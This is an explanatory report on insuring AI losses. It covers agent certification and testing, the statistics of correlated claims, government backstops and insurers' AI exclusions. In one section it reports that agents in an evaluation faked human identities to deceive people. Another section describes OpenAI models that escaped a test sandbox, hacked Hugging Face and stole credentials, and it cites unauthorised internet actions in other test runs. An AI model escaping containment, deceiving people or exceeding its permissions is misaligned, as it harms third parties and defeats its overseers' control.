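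AIUC, the start-up where Trout works, writes in its *Response to Consultation* that assessing the foundation model alone cannot show that a particular deployment has the right controls. AIUC sells assessments of deployments, so it has a reason to say this, but the technical point is sound. MLCommons takes the same position in its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026). Both were writing to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system.

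Testing the foundation model can still be useful. If a model readily follows instructions hidden in an invoice, every payment agent built on it starts with that weakness. But the grade covers only one component of the agent, so it is more like a rating for a brand of steel than for a car.

### What 1,000 successes would show

Suppose a tester gives the retailer's payment agent 1,000 independent tasks and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^1,000. The highest failure rate consistent with the result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

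(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05

which gives p of about 0.3%. Over a million similar payments, that would still allow about 3,000 failures. The agent may be much better than this, but the test cannot show it. If each failure cost an insurer $500, the expected claims could lie anywhere between almost nothing and $1.5 million.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the tester wrote 50 situations and reworded each one 20 times. If the agent handles all versions of a situation the same way, the test is equivalent to only 50 trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

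A bigger worry is that the tasks may not resemble real use. Say 1% of real payments involve a supplier that has recently changed its bank account, and the agent gets one in five of these wrong. A million payments would include 2,000 such failures. If the tester never thought of this situation, running more tasks from the same collection would not reveal the problem. MLCommons acknowledges that AILuminate's prompts are artificial and don't come from conversations with real malicious or vulnerable users, partly because collecting those conversations would raise privacy problems.

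*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) lists ways that benchmarks can mislead people, along with possible fixes. The list began with problems that MLCommons found in its own first safety benchmark. Such a checklist can make a test more trustworthy, but it cannot show that systems with better scores cause less harm to people.

### The existing candidates

AIUC wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and issues the certificates for it. The July 2026 release has 51 requirements, many of which concern policies, records and safeguards. Six call for outside testing at least every three months. These tests cover deliberate attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, invented facts, risks that the customer defines, and unauthorised use of tools. In AIUC's example, a tester tries to make an agent issue an unauthorised refund. The requirements, as listed in the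 filing, specify what to test and how often, but set no maximum failure rate.

Sigman (2026), an auditor at the firm Schellman, explains the process in *What is AIUC-1*. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's controls and helps to close them. It then attacks the agent to see how the agent fails, and an outside firm audits the evidence. The process takes most companies four to eight weeks. Sensiba, another audit firm, says that auditors review the agent's code, settings and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of hostile prompts. These checks are much more thorough than the questionnaires that cyber insurers relied on.

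The company being certified chooses which agent to submit and which auditor to hire. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser objects to this in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He objects even more to the fact that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and also sells insurance that certification makes available. He compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused claims. This gives them a good reason to test honestly, but only to the extent that AIUC itself bears the losses. IIHS, by contrast, takes no money from the companies whose cars it grades.

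AILuminate has a broader set of backers. Companies that sponsored the first version could have their systems included in the results. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons plans to offer developers practice and official tests, and to turn the results into a risk label for non-specialists. The label would be the nearest thing to a crashworthiness rating, but some of the programme's backers also make the systems it would grade. MLCommons named the models in its first safety results but, as its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* notes, left the names out of its early jailbreak results, so buyers and insurers could not use those results to choose between models.

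The UK government funds the AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell. The institute tests what frontier models can do, including whether they can hack into computer systems. A hacking test measures a dangerous ability, so it is more like a test of a car's top speed than a crash test. An insurer would still need to know how many people would misuse the ability and how well the safeguards work. Testing can also cause harm. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* that AI agents created fake human identities during one of the institute's evaluations and used them to deceive people.

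*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reinsurer Munich Re has insured companies since 2018 against drift, where an AI system becomes less accurate because the world no longer matches its training data. CSIS gives the example of a single-purpose tool for screening mortgages, whose performance Munich Re insures after evaluating it. A lender can check such a tool against known answers, and the insurer loses money if its evaluation was too generous. But the result is only for Munich Re and its customer, so other lenders can't look it up.

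| Test | What it covers | Who pays | Link to later losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | One company's AI agent and its controls | The company seeking the certificate | AIUC could compare results with claims on agents it helps insure |
| AILuminate | A chatbot's replies to prompts about 12 hazards | MLCommons' members and sponsors | MLCommons would need insurers' data |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities of frontier models | The UK government | Weak, because it measures what a model could do |
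| Munich Re's assessments | The accuracy of one system at one task | Munich Re, presumably recovering the cost through the premium | Munich Re has both the assessments and the claims |

None of the four appears to have published a comparison of test results with later losses. Munich Re may have made one privately, since it has years of policies to learn from.

Insurers could also require good AI management instead of a test. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends that insurers make cover depend on measures such as documentation, monitoring and plans for incidents, as cyber insurers do with security measures. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, already sets requirements for how a company manages AI. But a well-run company can still have an unreliable agent, and UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification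 Service Terms* (2026) state that a certificate under this standard does not guarantee the safety of any specific AI system. Insurers might also require the wrong measures because, as Schwarcz and Wolff find, there is no agreed set of safeguards.

### When does a changed model need a new certificate?

MLCommons has the strictest rule. If a company that advertises its AILuminate result changes the model's weights, standing instructions or safety features, it must present the system as untested. It must also label results from old versions of the benchmark as obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions. This rule comes closest to crash testing, but few businesses could work under it. A retailer that rewrote its agent's instructions every week, for example, would almost never have a valid result.

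AIUC repeats its technical tests at least every three months and the full assessment every year. In its filing, it also recommends reassessing the parts that could be affected by any change that could materially affect the risk, such as a new model, new tools, different spending limits, another group of customers or a serious near miss. This is sensible, but somebody has to notice the change and judge its importance. If the supplier replaced the model the day after a quarterly test and nobody told the retailer, the agent could run for almost three months on a model that nobody had tested in that job.

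UL also has a longer-lasting certificate for AI products, UL 3115, which runs for three years with annual checks, according to AI CERTS's *UL 3115*. That might suit an appliance with a fixed AI component, but three years is a long time for a product built on a model that its developer may replace within months.

A numerical trigger would leave less to judgment, but the choice of number is important. AIUC-1's examples of changes that need formal approval include one that moves performance on evaluations by 10%. That threshold could be far too loose for a payment agent. If the agent's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 99%, its performance would drop by less than 1%, but it would make ten times as many mistakes. The trigger should be based on the failure rate instead.

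Even then, a small test could miss a large change. If an update doubled the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, a tester running 1,000 tasks would expect two failures instead of one, which could easily be chance. With 50,000 tasks, the expected number would rise from 50 to 100, an obvious change. Computers can run that many simulated payments automatically after each update. So the best certificate for a changing product may be one that stays valid only while the supplier reruns an agreed set of tests on every new version and the failure rate stays below an agreed limit. This fits with MLCommons' suggestion that each result should state the version tested and the period for which it is valid.

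### Would a narrower test work now?

Much of the difficulty comes from trying to test an AI model for every use. The retailer's insurer has a smaller problem, because it only needs to know how reliably one agent makes payments. In 2025, MLCommons brought together 34 organisations to discuss a similar case, asking what tests a manager would need before launching an agent that can do only a few things, such as order goods or refund a customer (MLCommons, 2025). In its letter to the Financial Stability Board, MLCommons argues that a useful safety claim must state where the agent works, what it may and may not do, and which controls surround it.

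A test like this could meet most of the conditions that crash tests do, so the objection that AI cannot be tested is too strong for jobs like this. The main hazards are payments to the wrong account, in the wrong amount or without authority. Testers can run the same simulated payments on every agent, measure the loss in dollars, and record each agent's exact version and settings. Limits on payment size reduce the damage from anything the test misses.

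The agent would need a second test with deliberate attacks. An agent can pay 50,000 genuine invoices correctly and still pay a forged one. The draft scheme for grading agents that MLCommons (2025) released in December likewise distinguishes a system that works in usual circumstances from one that has shown it can resist attackers.

Cost is a more serious limitation. One crash test can apply to hundreds of thousands of identical cars, but a test of one retailer's agent applies only to that agent. It would be cheaper to test the payment agent as its maker sells it, with the main settings locked. If 500 retailers used it that way, one test would serve all of them, and a retailer that gave the agent wider powers would lose the benefit of the rating. The software firm that sells the agent would then be in the carmaker's position. Frontier developers would face indirect pressure if makers of payment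 agents began to avoid models that lowered their ratings.

Narrow tests would leave out the dangers that worry many supporters of AI insurance most. A test of how a model handles payments would not show whether the same model could help someone make a chemical weapon, or could escape from its developer's computers before it goes on sale.

### How to find out whether a test predicts claims

Researchers showed that IIHS's ratings were useful by comparing them with deaths in real crashes. An equivalent study for AI could begin with one kind of product, such as agents that issue refunds. Testers would give every agent the same test before its insurance began. Insurers would then record each agent's version, number of refunds and every claim. After a year, researchers would compare claims per million refunds between agents with high and low scores, allowing for differences in the size of refunds,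 the customers' industries and how often a person had to approve a decision. Deductibles would have to be the same for everyone, or at least known, because businesses don't claim for losses they must pay themselves.

The number of claims needed depends mostly on how well the test predicts claims. Suppose high-scoring and low-scoring agents each handle half of all refunds. If high-scoring agents cause half as many claims as low-scoring ones, researchers would need about 75 claims in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one claim a year per 100 businesses, they would have to follow about 7,500 businesses for a year. If high-scoring agents caused only 12% fewer claims, similar to the difference in driver deaths between cars rated good and poor in the small overlap test, researchers would need about 1,900 claims and more than 190,000 businesses.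 Claims that share a cause, such as one faulty update, would raise these numbers.

Researchers could learn faster by counting mistakes that never led to insurance claims, such as when an agent refunds the wrong customer, who then returns the money. Such mistakes should be much more common than claims. Researchers would then need to check whether agents that make more of them also cost insurers more.

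Careful companies may both choose higher-scoring agents and supervise them better, so they could have fewer claims even if the test measured nothing useful. To reduce this problem, researchers could track the same businesses before and after updates that changed their agents' scores. If, across many updates, claims tended to fall when scores rose, and vice versa, the businesses' own habits would be a less likely explanation.

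The models in the first year's results would probably be out of date before anyone finished the analysis. The study would still be valuable if it covered several generations of models, because it would check whether the test's scores predict claims. If better scores went with fewer claims in each generation, insurers would have some reason to trust a new model's score before it had a claims record. Some insurers are well placed to take part. Armilla, for example, sells AI insurance, already links its assessments to coverage, and has joined a consortium that is writing certification standards.

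Insurers' records could only be used to validate tests for fairly common losses. Airbags prevented deaths without reducing ordinary injury claims. Similarly, a test that identified AI models capable of causing a rare disaster might look useless in an insurer's records until the disaster happened.

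## Can insurers bear AI losses that strike many customers at once?

An insurer could know the average risk of AI exactly and still go bankrupt if too many losses came in the same year. Car insurers seldom face this problem. With AI, however, thousands of firms can build their products on the same foundation model, and a fault in that model may affect all of them within hours.

### Why extra customers stop helping

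Suppose an insurer sells N equal policies, and the yearly loss on each has a standard deviation of s, which measures how far losses typically stray from their average. Let r be the correlation between any two policies' losses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the total is s² for each policy, plus r × s² for each of the N × (N − 1) ways of matching one policy with another. Dividing by N² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average loss per policy:

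s × √[(1 + (N − 1) × r) ÷ N]

With 10,000 independent policies, the uncertainty in the average loss per policy is 0.01s, which is 99% less than for a single policy. If losses have a correlation of only 0.05, it is about 0.22s. Selling a million policies would barely reduce it, because it can never fall below s × √r, where r is the correlation. The 10,000 correlated policies spread the risk no better than 20 independent ones.

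Even a correlation of 0.05 can expose an insurer to a very bad year. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $100,000, as in the earlier examples, and all use the same AI model. Most of the 1% comes from ordinary, independent mistakes. The rest comes from a serious fault in the model, which has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and would cause a loss at about 22% of the firms. That is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05.

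| | All losses independent | Shared fault possible |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per policy | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total claims in a typical year | $10 million | $7.8 million |
| Total claims in a year with the fault | No such year | $231 million |
| Extra capital needed to survive all but the worst year in 200 | $2.6 million | About $221 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital per policy, if investors want 8% | About $20 | About $1,770 |

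Before expenses, the shared fault raises the price of a policy from about $1,020 to $2,770, although the average firm faces no more risk than before. Many firms would refuse to pay the higher price.

The insurer would also struggle to learn about the fault from its claims, because there is an 82% chance that 20 years would pass without the fault appearing. During that time, a rival that set prices from past claims could charge about $780 and seem better run.

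### How much do users of one model have in common?

Leung and colleagues describe three ways one model could cause claims at many firms. An update could make it invent facts in response to certain prompts, attackers could find a hole in the systems that run it, or a regulator could order its withdrawal. They write that every insured firm using the failed model would face a claim at the same time. That claim is too strong, because firms use a model for different jobs. If an update made the model misread invoices, it could cost retailers that use it in payment agents a lot of money without harming a firm that uses it to write advertisements. At some retailers, an employee would also catch the mistake.

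An insurer can limit the damage by spreading its customers over several models. If equal numbers of customers used each of four models with unrelated faults, the standard deviation in the example would fall by half, from 0.22s to 0.11s. But the insurer would need to know which model each customer uses, and insurers rarely collect this information. Customers could also keep a second provider in reserve, as Leung and colleagues suggest. A reserve model helps when the main one goes offline, but much less when the main one keeps running and pays the wrong accounts without anyone noticing.

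Cars will become more like AI in this respect as software takes over the driving. A faulty release could cause driverless cars to crash in several cities in the same week.

A hurricane damages thousands of Florida houses at once, and reinsurers cope by also covering Japanese earthquakes and European floods. They could cover AI losses alongside these disasters, because a faulty AI model doesn't make an earthquake any likelier. CSIS concludes that traditional reinsurance pooling does not work when one model can cause losses everywhere, but this applies to a pool that contains only AI risks. A reinsurer with a broader pool would still have to estimate the worst plausible AI loss, with far less evidence than it has for hurricanes. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, adds that AI losses may fall on many kinds of insurance at once, so a reinsurer would have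 to add up its exposure across all of them.

### Many medium losses, one large loss or a catastrophe

If 10,000 retailers each lose $50,000 because their AI payment agents fail at the same time, the losses total $500 million. A court could also order one frontier developer to pay $500 million. Insurers would find the court order easier to handle, because they know who the developer is and several of them can agree in advance to each pay a fixed share of its losses. But an insurer may not know how many of the retailers it covers are exposed to the same failure until they make claims.

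Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon draws the same distinction. He told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. In a remark that CSIS quotes, he said they cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that becomes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Ten thousand losses of $50,000 would total $500 million, no more than the single loss Kalinich thinks insurers could bear. The danger is that the total isn't fixed in advance. If each retailer's policy has a limit of $1 million, 10,000 policies expose insurers to as much as $10 billion.

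The same fault can produce many small claims or one very large one, depending on who is liable. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, cap what it owes a customer at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A retailer that pays $2,000 a year and loses $50,000 could recover at most $2,000. If all 10,000 retailers had that loss, the developer would owe at most $20 million of the $500 million total, and the retailers and their insurers would bear the rest. If the law made the developer pay for everything, there would be one very large claim instead.

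Losses from an AI catastrophe would exceed all the capital that private insurers could supply, no matter who is liable. Weil compares such a catastrophe to COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

### What the insurability assessments found

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Five are actuarial, including whether losses happen at random and how large the worst one could be. Two concern the market (affordable premiums and adequate policy limits), and two concern law and public policy. The Geneva Association applied all nine to generative AI in October 2025. In summarizing that work, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) singles out three criteria that generative AI fails: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what customers know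 about their AI systems and what insurers can find out.

Later accounts are less consistent. The main text of the CSIS report lists the same three criteria as failed, five as under strain and one as satisfied. Its list of key judgments replaces average loss with loss frequency among the failures and puts all six remaining criteria at risk. The original does not support that list. The Geneva Association finds the frequency of AI losses hard to estimate now but expects enough losses in the medium term. It also calls its ratings subjective and open to debate.

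The Geneva Association covers correlated losses partly under the maximum possible loss, one of the nine criteria, rather than as a separate criterion. One of its examples is faulty or malicious AI-written code that disrupts services on a massive scale.

Leung and colleagues condense Berliner's list to six criteria, one of which is that losses be independent of each other. They judge that hallucination, where a model invents facts, and a model's drift into lower accuracy both meet all six. In their table, dependence on a few foundation models fails three, because losses are not independent, the worst loss has no upper bound, and no premium would suit both insurer and customer. In their text, they name only independence and the premium as binding constraints. Leaving out the unbounded loss is easier to defend, because policy limits cap what insurers pay even when nothing limits the harm.

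Hallucination passes the independence test only on the assumption that each firm's mistakes are separate. If an update made a model invent facts for all its users, claims for hallucination would be correlated too. An insurer therefore has to know what caused the mistakes, as well as their type, to tell whether it can pool the losses.

### How large are the losses, and how much cover exists?

The figures below come from Trout, CSIS, AI Central and Weil. They measure different things, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

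| Event or cover | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks | Up to $300 million | Policy limit reported in October 2025 |
| Loss from one company that insurers could absorb | $400–500 million | Kalinich's view |
| CrowdStrike's faulty software update, 2024 | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Early estimates of insured losses |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | Amount it agreed to pay |
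| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | $3 billion | Insured losses |
| US cyber catastrophe expected once in 250 years | $30 billion | Insured losses, estimated in 2023 |
| September 11 attacks | $32.5 billion | Insured losses in 2001 dollars, out of about $80 billion in damage |
| COVID-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | Estimated total cost |

The closest precedent for a faulty AI model is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when an update to the company's security software crashed computers around the world and many unrelated companies suffered losses on the same day. Trout reports that cyber premiums did not rise much afterwards. Leung and colleagues write that their thesis would be wrong if an AI provider's failure caused widespread losses without much disruption to insurance. The CrowdStrike outage, which involved ordinary software, came close to meeting that condition. But part of cyber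 insurers' resilience comes from exclusions and low limits for catastrophes, which leave losses with their customers.

Cyber insurers' low payouts in 2017 are weaker evidence that they had priced in NotPetya than Trout suggests, because many of the losses fell on policies that were not written with cyberattacks in mind. The drugmaker Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion, mostly from its property insurers. The results of cyber policies cannot show whether anyone had charged for the risk of cyberattack losses on other policies. Specialist AI insurers might likewise report good results while ordinary liability policies paid for most of the damage.

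Among frontier developers, OpenAI's $300 million of insurance cover would have paid a fifth of Anthropic's settlement. CSIS still used that figure in its 2026 report, and noted that Anthropic was paying the settlement from its own funds. The settlement shows how small the available cover is, but it was one company's loss in one copyright dispute, so it isn't evidence about whether AI losses are correlated.

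Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A captive can help a developer set money aside and buy reinsurance, but any loss it doesn't pass on to reinsurers still falls on the developer.

Trout expects that insurers won't offer a frontier developer much more than $500 million of catastrophe cover unless the government intervenes. The same paper treats roughly $20 billion as the most they could provide for one company. If both figures are about right, insurers would be willing to sell only a small fraction of the cover they could provide. CSIS notes that a large company can already buy billions of dollars of cover for its property.

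### How nuclear operators share the cost

In the early years of commercial nuclear power, US utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, settled who would be liable for an accident, and promised government money for losses above what insurers would pay. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to supply the private insurance. Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with payments from the industry.

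| Layer | Who pays | Amount in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurance pool, for the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Second | The operators of all the country's reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
| Above both | Congress decides after the accident | No fixed amount |

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. The pool pays the first $500 million, and the operators of about 95 reactors share the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The operator whose reactor had the accident owes the same $100 million as the operator of a well-run reactor, which is only about 1% of the damage. It has other reasons to be careful, since it would also lose a very expensive plant. The shared payment has more effect on the other operators, because it gives them a reason to watch one another.

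Weil suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which every frontier developer would owe a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them caused. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise only $790 million. To raise $15 billion, each would have to pay $3 billion. One advantage of the small number is that the developer at fault would pay a fifth of the shared bill, instead of about 1% as with reactors. However, an AI catastrophe could ruin the whole industry's business just when the other developers had to pay.

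The nuclear scheme also limits what operators owe. Weil objects in an earlier essay, *Your AI Breaks It?*, that a cap suits a law meant to compensate victims, not one meant to prevent catastrophes. Operators pay nothing for damage above the cap. Weil's later proposal borrows the shared payments but not the cap.

### How the United States covers terrorism

Congress responded to the shortage of terrorism cover after September 11 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under the 2019 renewal, insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government helps pay once insured losses from certified attacks pass $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of insurance the Act covers. The government then pays 80% of the rest. The scheme covers up to $100 billion of losses a year, including the insurers' share, though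 Weil points out that Congress could change this limit.

An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in terrorism claims would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The government would pay the other $800 million. It charges insurers nothing in advance but can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on business policyholders across the country.

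Because the federal layer is free until after an attack, its price gives no one a reason to take precautions. This probably does limited harm with terrorism, since the owner of an office tower can do little to stop an attack. An AI developer has much more control over whether its model causes a disaster, so free cover could make the developer much less careful. Leung and colleagues compare six ways of dealing with a failure at an AI provider and rate the risk of moral hazard highest for a government backstop. Trout would reduce this risk by having the government charge for its layer, but notes that methods for setting the price need a lot more work.

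### Would a backstop suit AI?

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop that would take effect in stages and draw on both the nuclear and the terrorism schemes. It says the nuclear scheme would be difficult to copy because a foundation model may be part of millions of business processes that no single regulator supervises. The country's roughly 100 commercial reactors, by contrast, are in known places under one regulator, and an accident at one of them is a single, local event.

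Somebody would therefore have to decide which claims belonged to one disaster. Thousands of payment agents might send money to the wrong accounts in the same month, some because of a faulty update and others because their owners had given them careless instructions. If government money were available only for losses caused by the update, every retailer and insurer would have a reason to blame the update.

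The same difficulty has held back catastrophe bonds for AI losses. Investors in these bonds earn interest, but they lose their money to the insurer if a stated event occurs, such as a hurricane of a given strength. Leung and colleagues write that nobody has issued one for AI because there is no accepted event to trigger payment. A bond that paid out when a model went offline for 12 hours would pay nothing if the model stayed online and made expensive mistakes. Leung and colleagues expect contracts and backup providers to come first, then insurance companies owned by groups of customers, and a government backstop last, because no AI disaster has yet made one politically urgent.

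Governments would also have to justify asking taxpayers to take the risk. Tran (2026) observes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that governments sometimes act as reinsurers of last resort for disasters on the scale of a nuclear accident. Clear public benefits justify such support for vaccines and low-carbon energy, but Tran doubts that the same justification extends to every private use of AI. A government backstop could also make frontier AI look cheaper than it is if developers kept the profits while the public covered the worst losses.

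### Does a large exposure make insurers more careful?

Trout expects insurers to work hardest at prevention when they have a lot of money at stake with a few customers. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. This makes sense, because inspecting a small customer can cost as much as inspecting a large one. A $500,000 inspection is 0.1% of the limit on a $500 million policy, but ten times the limit on a $50,000 policy.

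The nuclear pool is the best example. Its staff includes nuclear engineers, and the ratings it gives plants after inspecting them agree to some extent with the federal regulator's reports, so the ratings seem to measure something real. This doesn't show that the insurers made plants safer than the regulator would have alone. The pool also has a monopoly on part of the cover that operators must buy, which makes its position more secure than that of most insurers.

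The history of terrorism insurance is less encouraging. Insurers had an enormous exposure before September 2001, but Trout notes that US insurers reacted little to earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They started to model the risk seriously only after September 11. So a large exposure makes insurers careful only once they notice it. Trout also accepts that insurers who notice a new catastrophic risk typically stop covering it, which is one reason to want the law to require cover.

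Correlated losses at many small firms are a harder case for this argument, because no single retailer's policy would justify an expensive inspection. But the insurer could test the model that all the retailers depend on. A $500,000 test would cost $50 per retailer if 10,000 retailers used the model. Their reliance on one model makes their losses correlated, but it also lets one test cover them all, much as one crash rating serves everyone who buys the same car. The insurer would still need access to the model and a way to get its developer to respond.

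### Do precautions against ordinary losses also prevent catastrophes?

A policy limit gives the insurer less reason to prevent the worst disasters. Suppose a developer has $2 billion of cover and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Containing its models better would halve that chance and cost $3 million a year. This would reduce society's expected losses by $50 million a year but the insurer's by only $1 million, because the insurer would never pay more than $2 billion. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving as a discount, the developer would have to pay the other $2 million itself, which it might do to protect its own assets.

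Weil concedes this point for losses that are enormous but very unlikely. Such risks would hardly affect premiums because the insurer could not pay for the catastrophe either, so it would have no more at stake than a hired auditor. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

Weil also argues that better security against theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents would prevent many insurable losses and make a catastrophe less likely. If the containment in the example also cut the yearly chance of an ordinary $150 million loss from 4% to 2%, it would save the insurer another $3 million a year on average, for a total of $4 million. The insurer could then offer a discount large enough to pay for the containment.

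The argument fails where a precaution prevents only catastrophes. For example, a developer might pay for research into whether a model is behaving well just until it gets a chance to escape human control. If the model caused no trouble before then, the research would prevent no ordinary claims, and the insurer's only reason to encourage the research would be the $1 million.

### What the July 2026 breach shows about the overlap

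Weil's evidence is OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to CSIS, OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards to test their hacking skills in a sealed environment. The models found an unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them and reached the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, having inferred that the test answers were stored there. They stole credentials but did not touch customer data.

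This is good evidence that similar failures could lead to both small and very large losses. Stronger containment would have protected Hugging Face, and it would also help if a more dangerous model tried to escape. The problem evidently extended beyond one careless experiment. CSIS reports that one of Meta's models hacked an outside company during a similar test, and that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of the UK AI Security Institute's 122 test runs.

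The breach is much weaker evidence that insurers would pay for better containment. It caused little damage, and Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for a full record of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. If such incidents rarely lead to claims, preventing them saves an insurer little. Charging more after every escape could even make matters worse, because a developer that never tested its models for hacking would have fewer escapes to report. An insurer would do better to charge according to how well the developer contains its tests.

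Weil's earlier essay proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a near miss, a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The added damages would reflect the larger risk. This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the biggest insurable loss were $1 billion and there were 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, the damages could account for a disaster 1,000 times as large, or $1 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they could account for a disaster of at most $10 billion.

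Some US states don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so developers there would have to pay them directly. Courts would also have to estimate how close each incident came to disaster. The escapes in 2026 suggest that warnings may be fairly common, but we can't tell from them how many to expect for each catastrophe.

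## Why have insurers been excluding AI since 2025, and who still covers it?

Many businesses have had insurance against AI losses without asking for it. Suppose a retailer's chatbot tells a shopper to mix two cleaning products, and the shopper is injured by the fumes. An older general liability policy doesn't mention AI, so the retailer's insurer would probably have to pay, just as it would if a shop assistant had given the same advice. Insurers and lawyers call this silent AI cover.

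Insurers have generally charged nothing for silent AI cover. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which CSIS quotes, said in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. AIUC estimated in a July 2026 report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it benefits when silent cover looks alarming, but Lockton Re's account is consistent with AIUC's.

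Customers can't rely on silent cover either. Leung and colleagues point out that an insurer and its customer may disagree about whether AI caused a loss, was the tool someone used to cause it, or was just part of the circumstances. Cover under some cyber and technology policies also depends on what "user" means. If it means an employee or contractor, the insurer may not have to pay for what an AI agent does on its own, even if the policy has no AI exclusion.

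Insurers had the same problem with hacking, as the 2017 NotPetya claims on property policies showed. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, then required property policies to state by 2020 whether they covered or excluded cyber losses. Leung and colleagues suggest that US regulators set a similar disclosure standard for AI, because existing guidance mostly concerns insurers' own use of AI.

### From one insurer's exclusion to a standard form

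W. R. Berkley, a US commercial insurer, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025. That July, Verisk filed optional exclusions for generative AI with state regulators. Most US general liability insurers base their policies on standard forms drafted by Verisk's subsidiary ISO, so they could adopt the exclusions without writing their own. Insurers began filing to do so within a month.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims. AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions but wanted the option, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. Verisk's forms for excluding AI took effect in January 2026, and by April, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers had also filed to use them or their own equivalents. On July 10, Verisk confirmed that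 it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

Insurers gave several reasons for excluding AI. AIG said in its filing that claims would probably increase. Mosaic, which insures some software that uses AI, told the Financial Times that the output of large language models was too unpredictable to underwrite and called them "a black box". Insurers also fear that one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. As a precaution, an insurer can also file for permission now and decide later whether to use it.

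### What each exclusion removes

| Exclusion | Policies it changes | Claims it removes | What counts as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers' liability, professional errors, fiduciary liability | Any claim arising from the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone, or from the company's statements about AI | Any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
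| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI | A machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | The same |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, which covers harm from goods sold and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI | The same |

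National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces Berkley's exclusion in full. The wording can affect a company that uses no AI, because it excludes claims over the company's failure to detect content that someone else made with AI. If a fraudster used a fake video to trick the retailer's staff, and shareholders sued the directors over poor controls, the directors' insurer could refuse to pay. The exclusion also applies to claims over promises made by a chatbot, like the one Air Canada lost.

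Verisk's narrower forms apply only to generative AI, and they change policies that mainly cover injuries and damage to physical property. The retailer's misdirected payment was a purely financial loss, which a general liability policy was unlikely to cover even without an AI exclusion. Berkley's exclusion matters more for such mistakes because it applies to professional errors.

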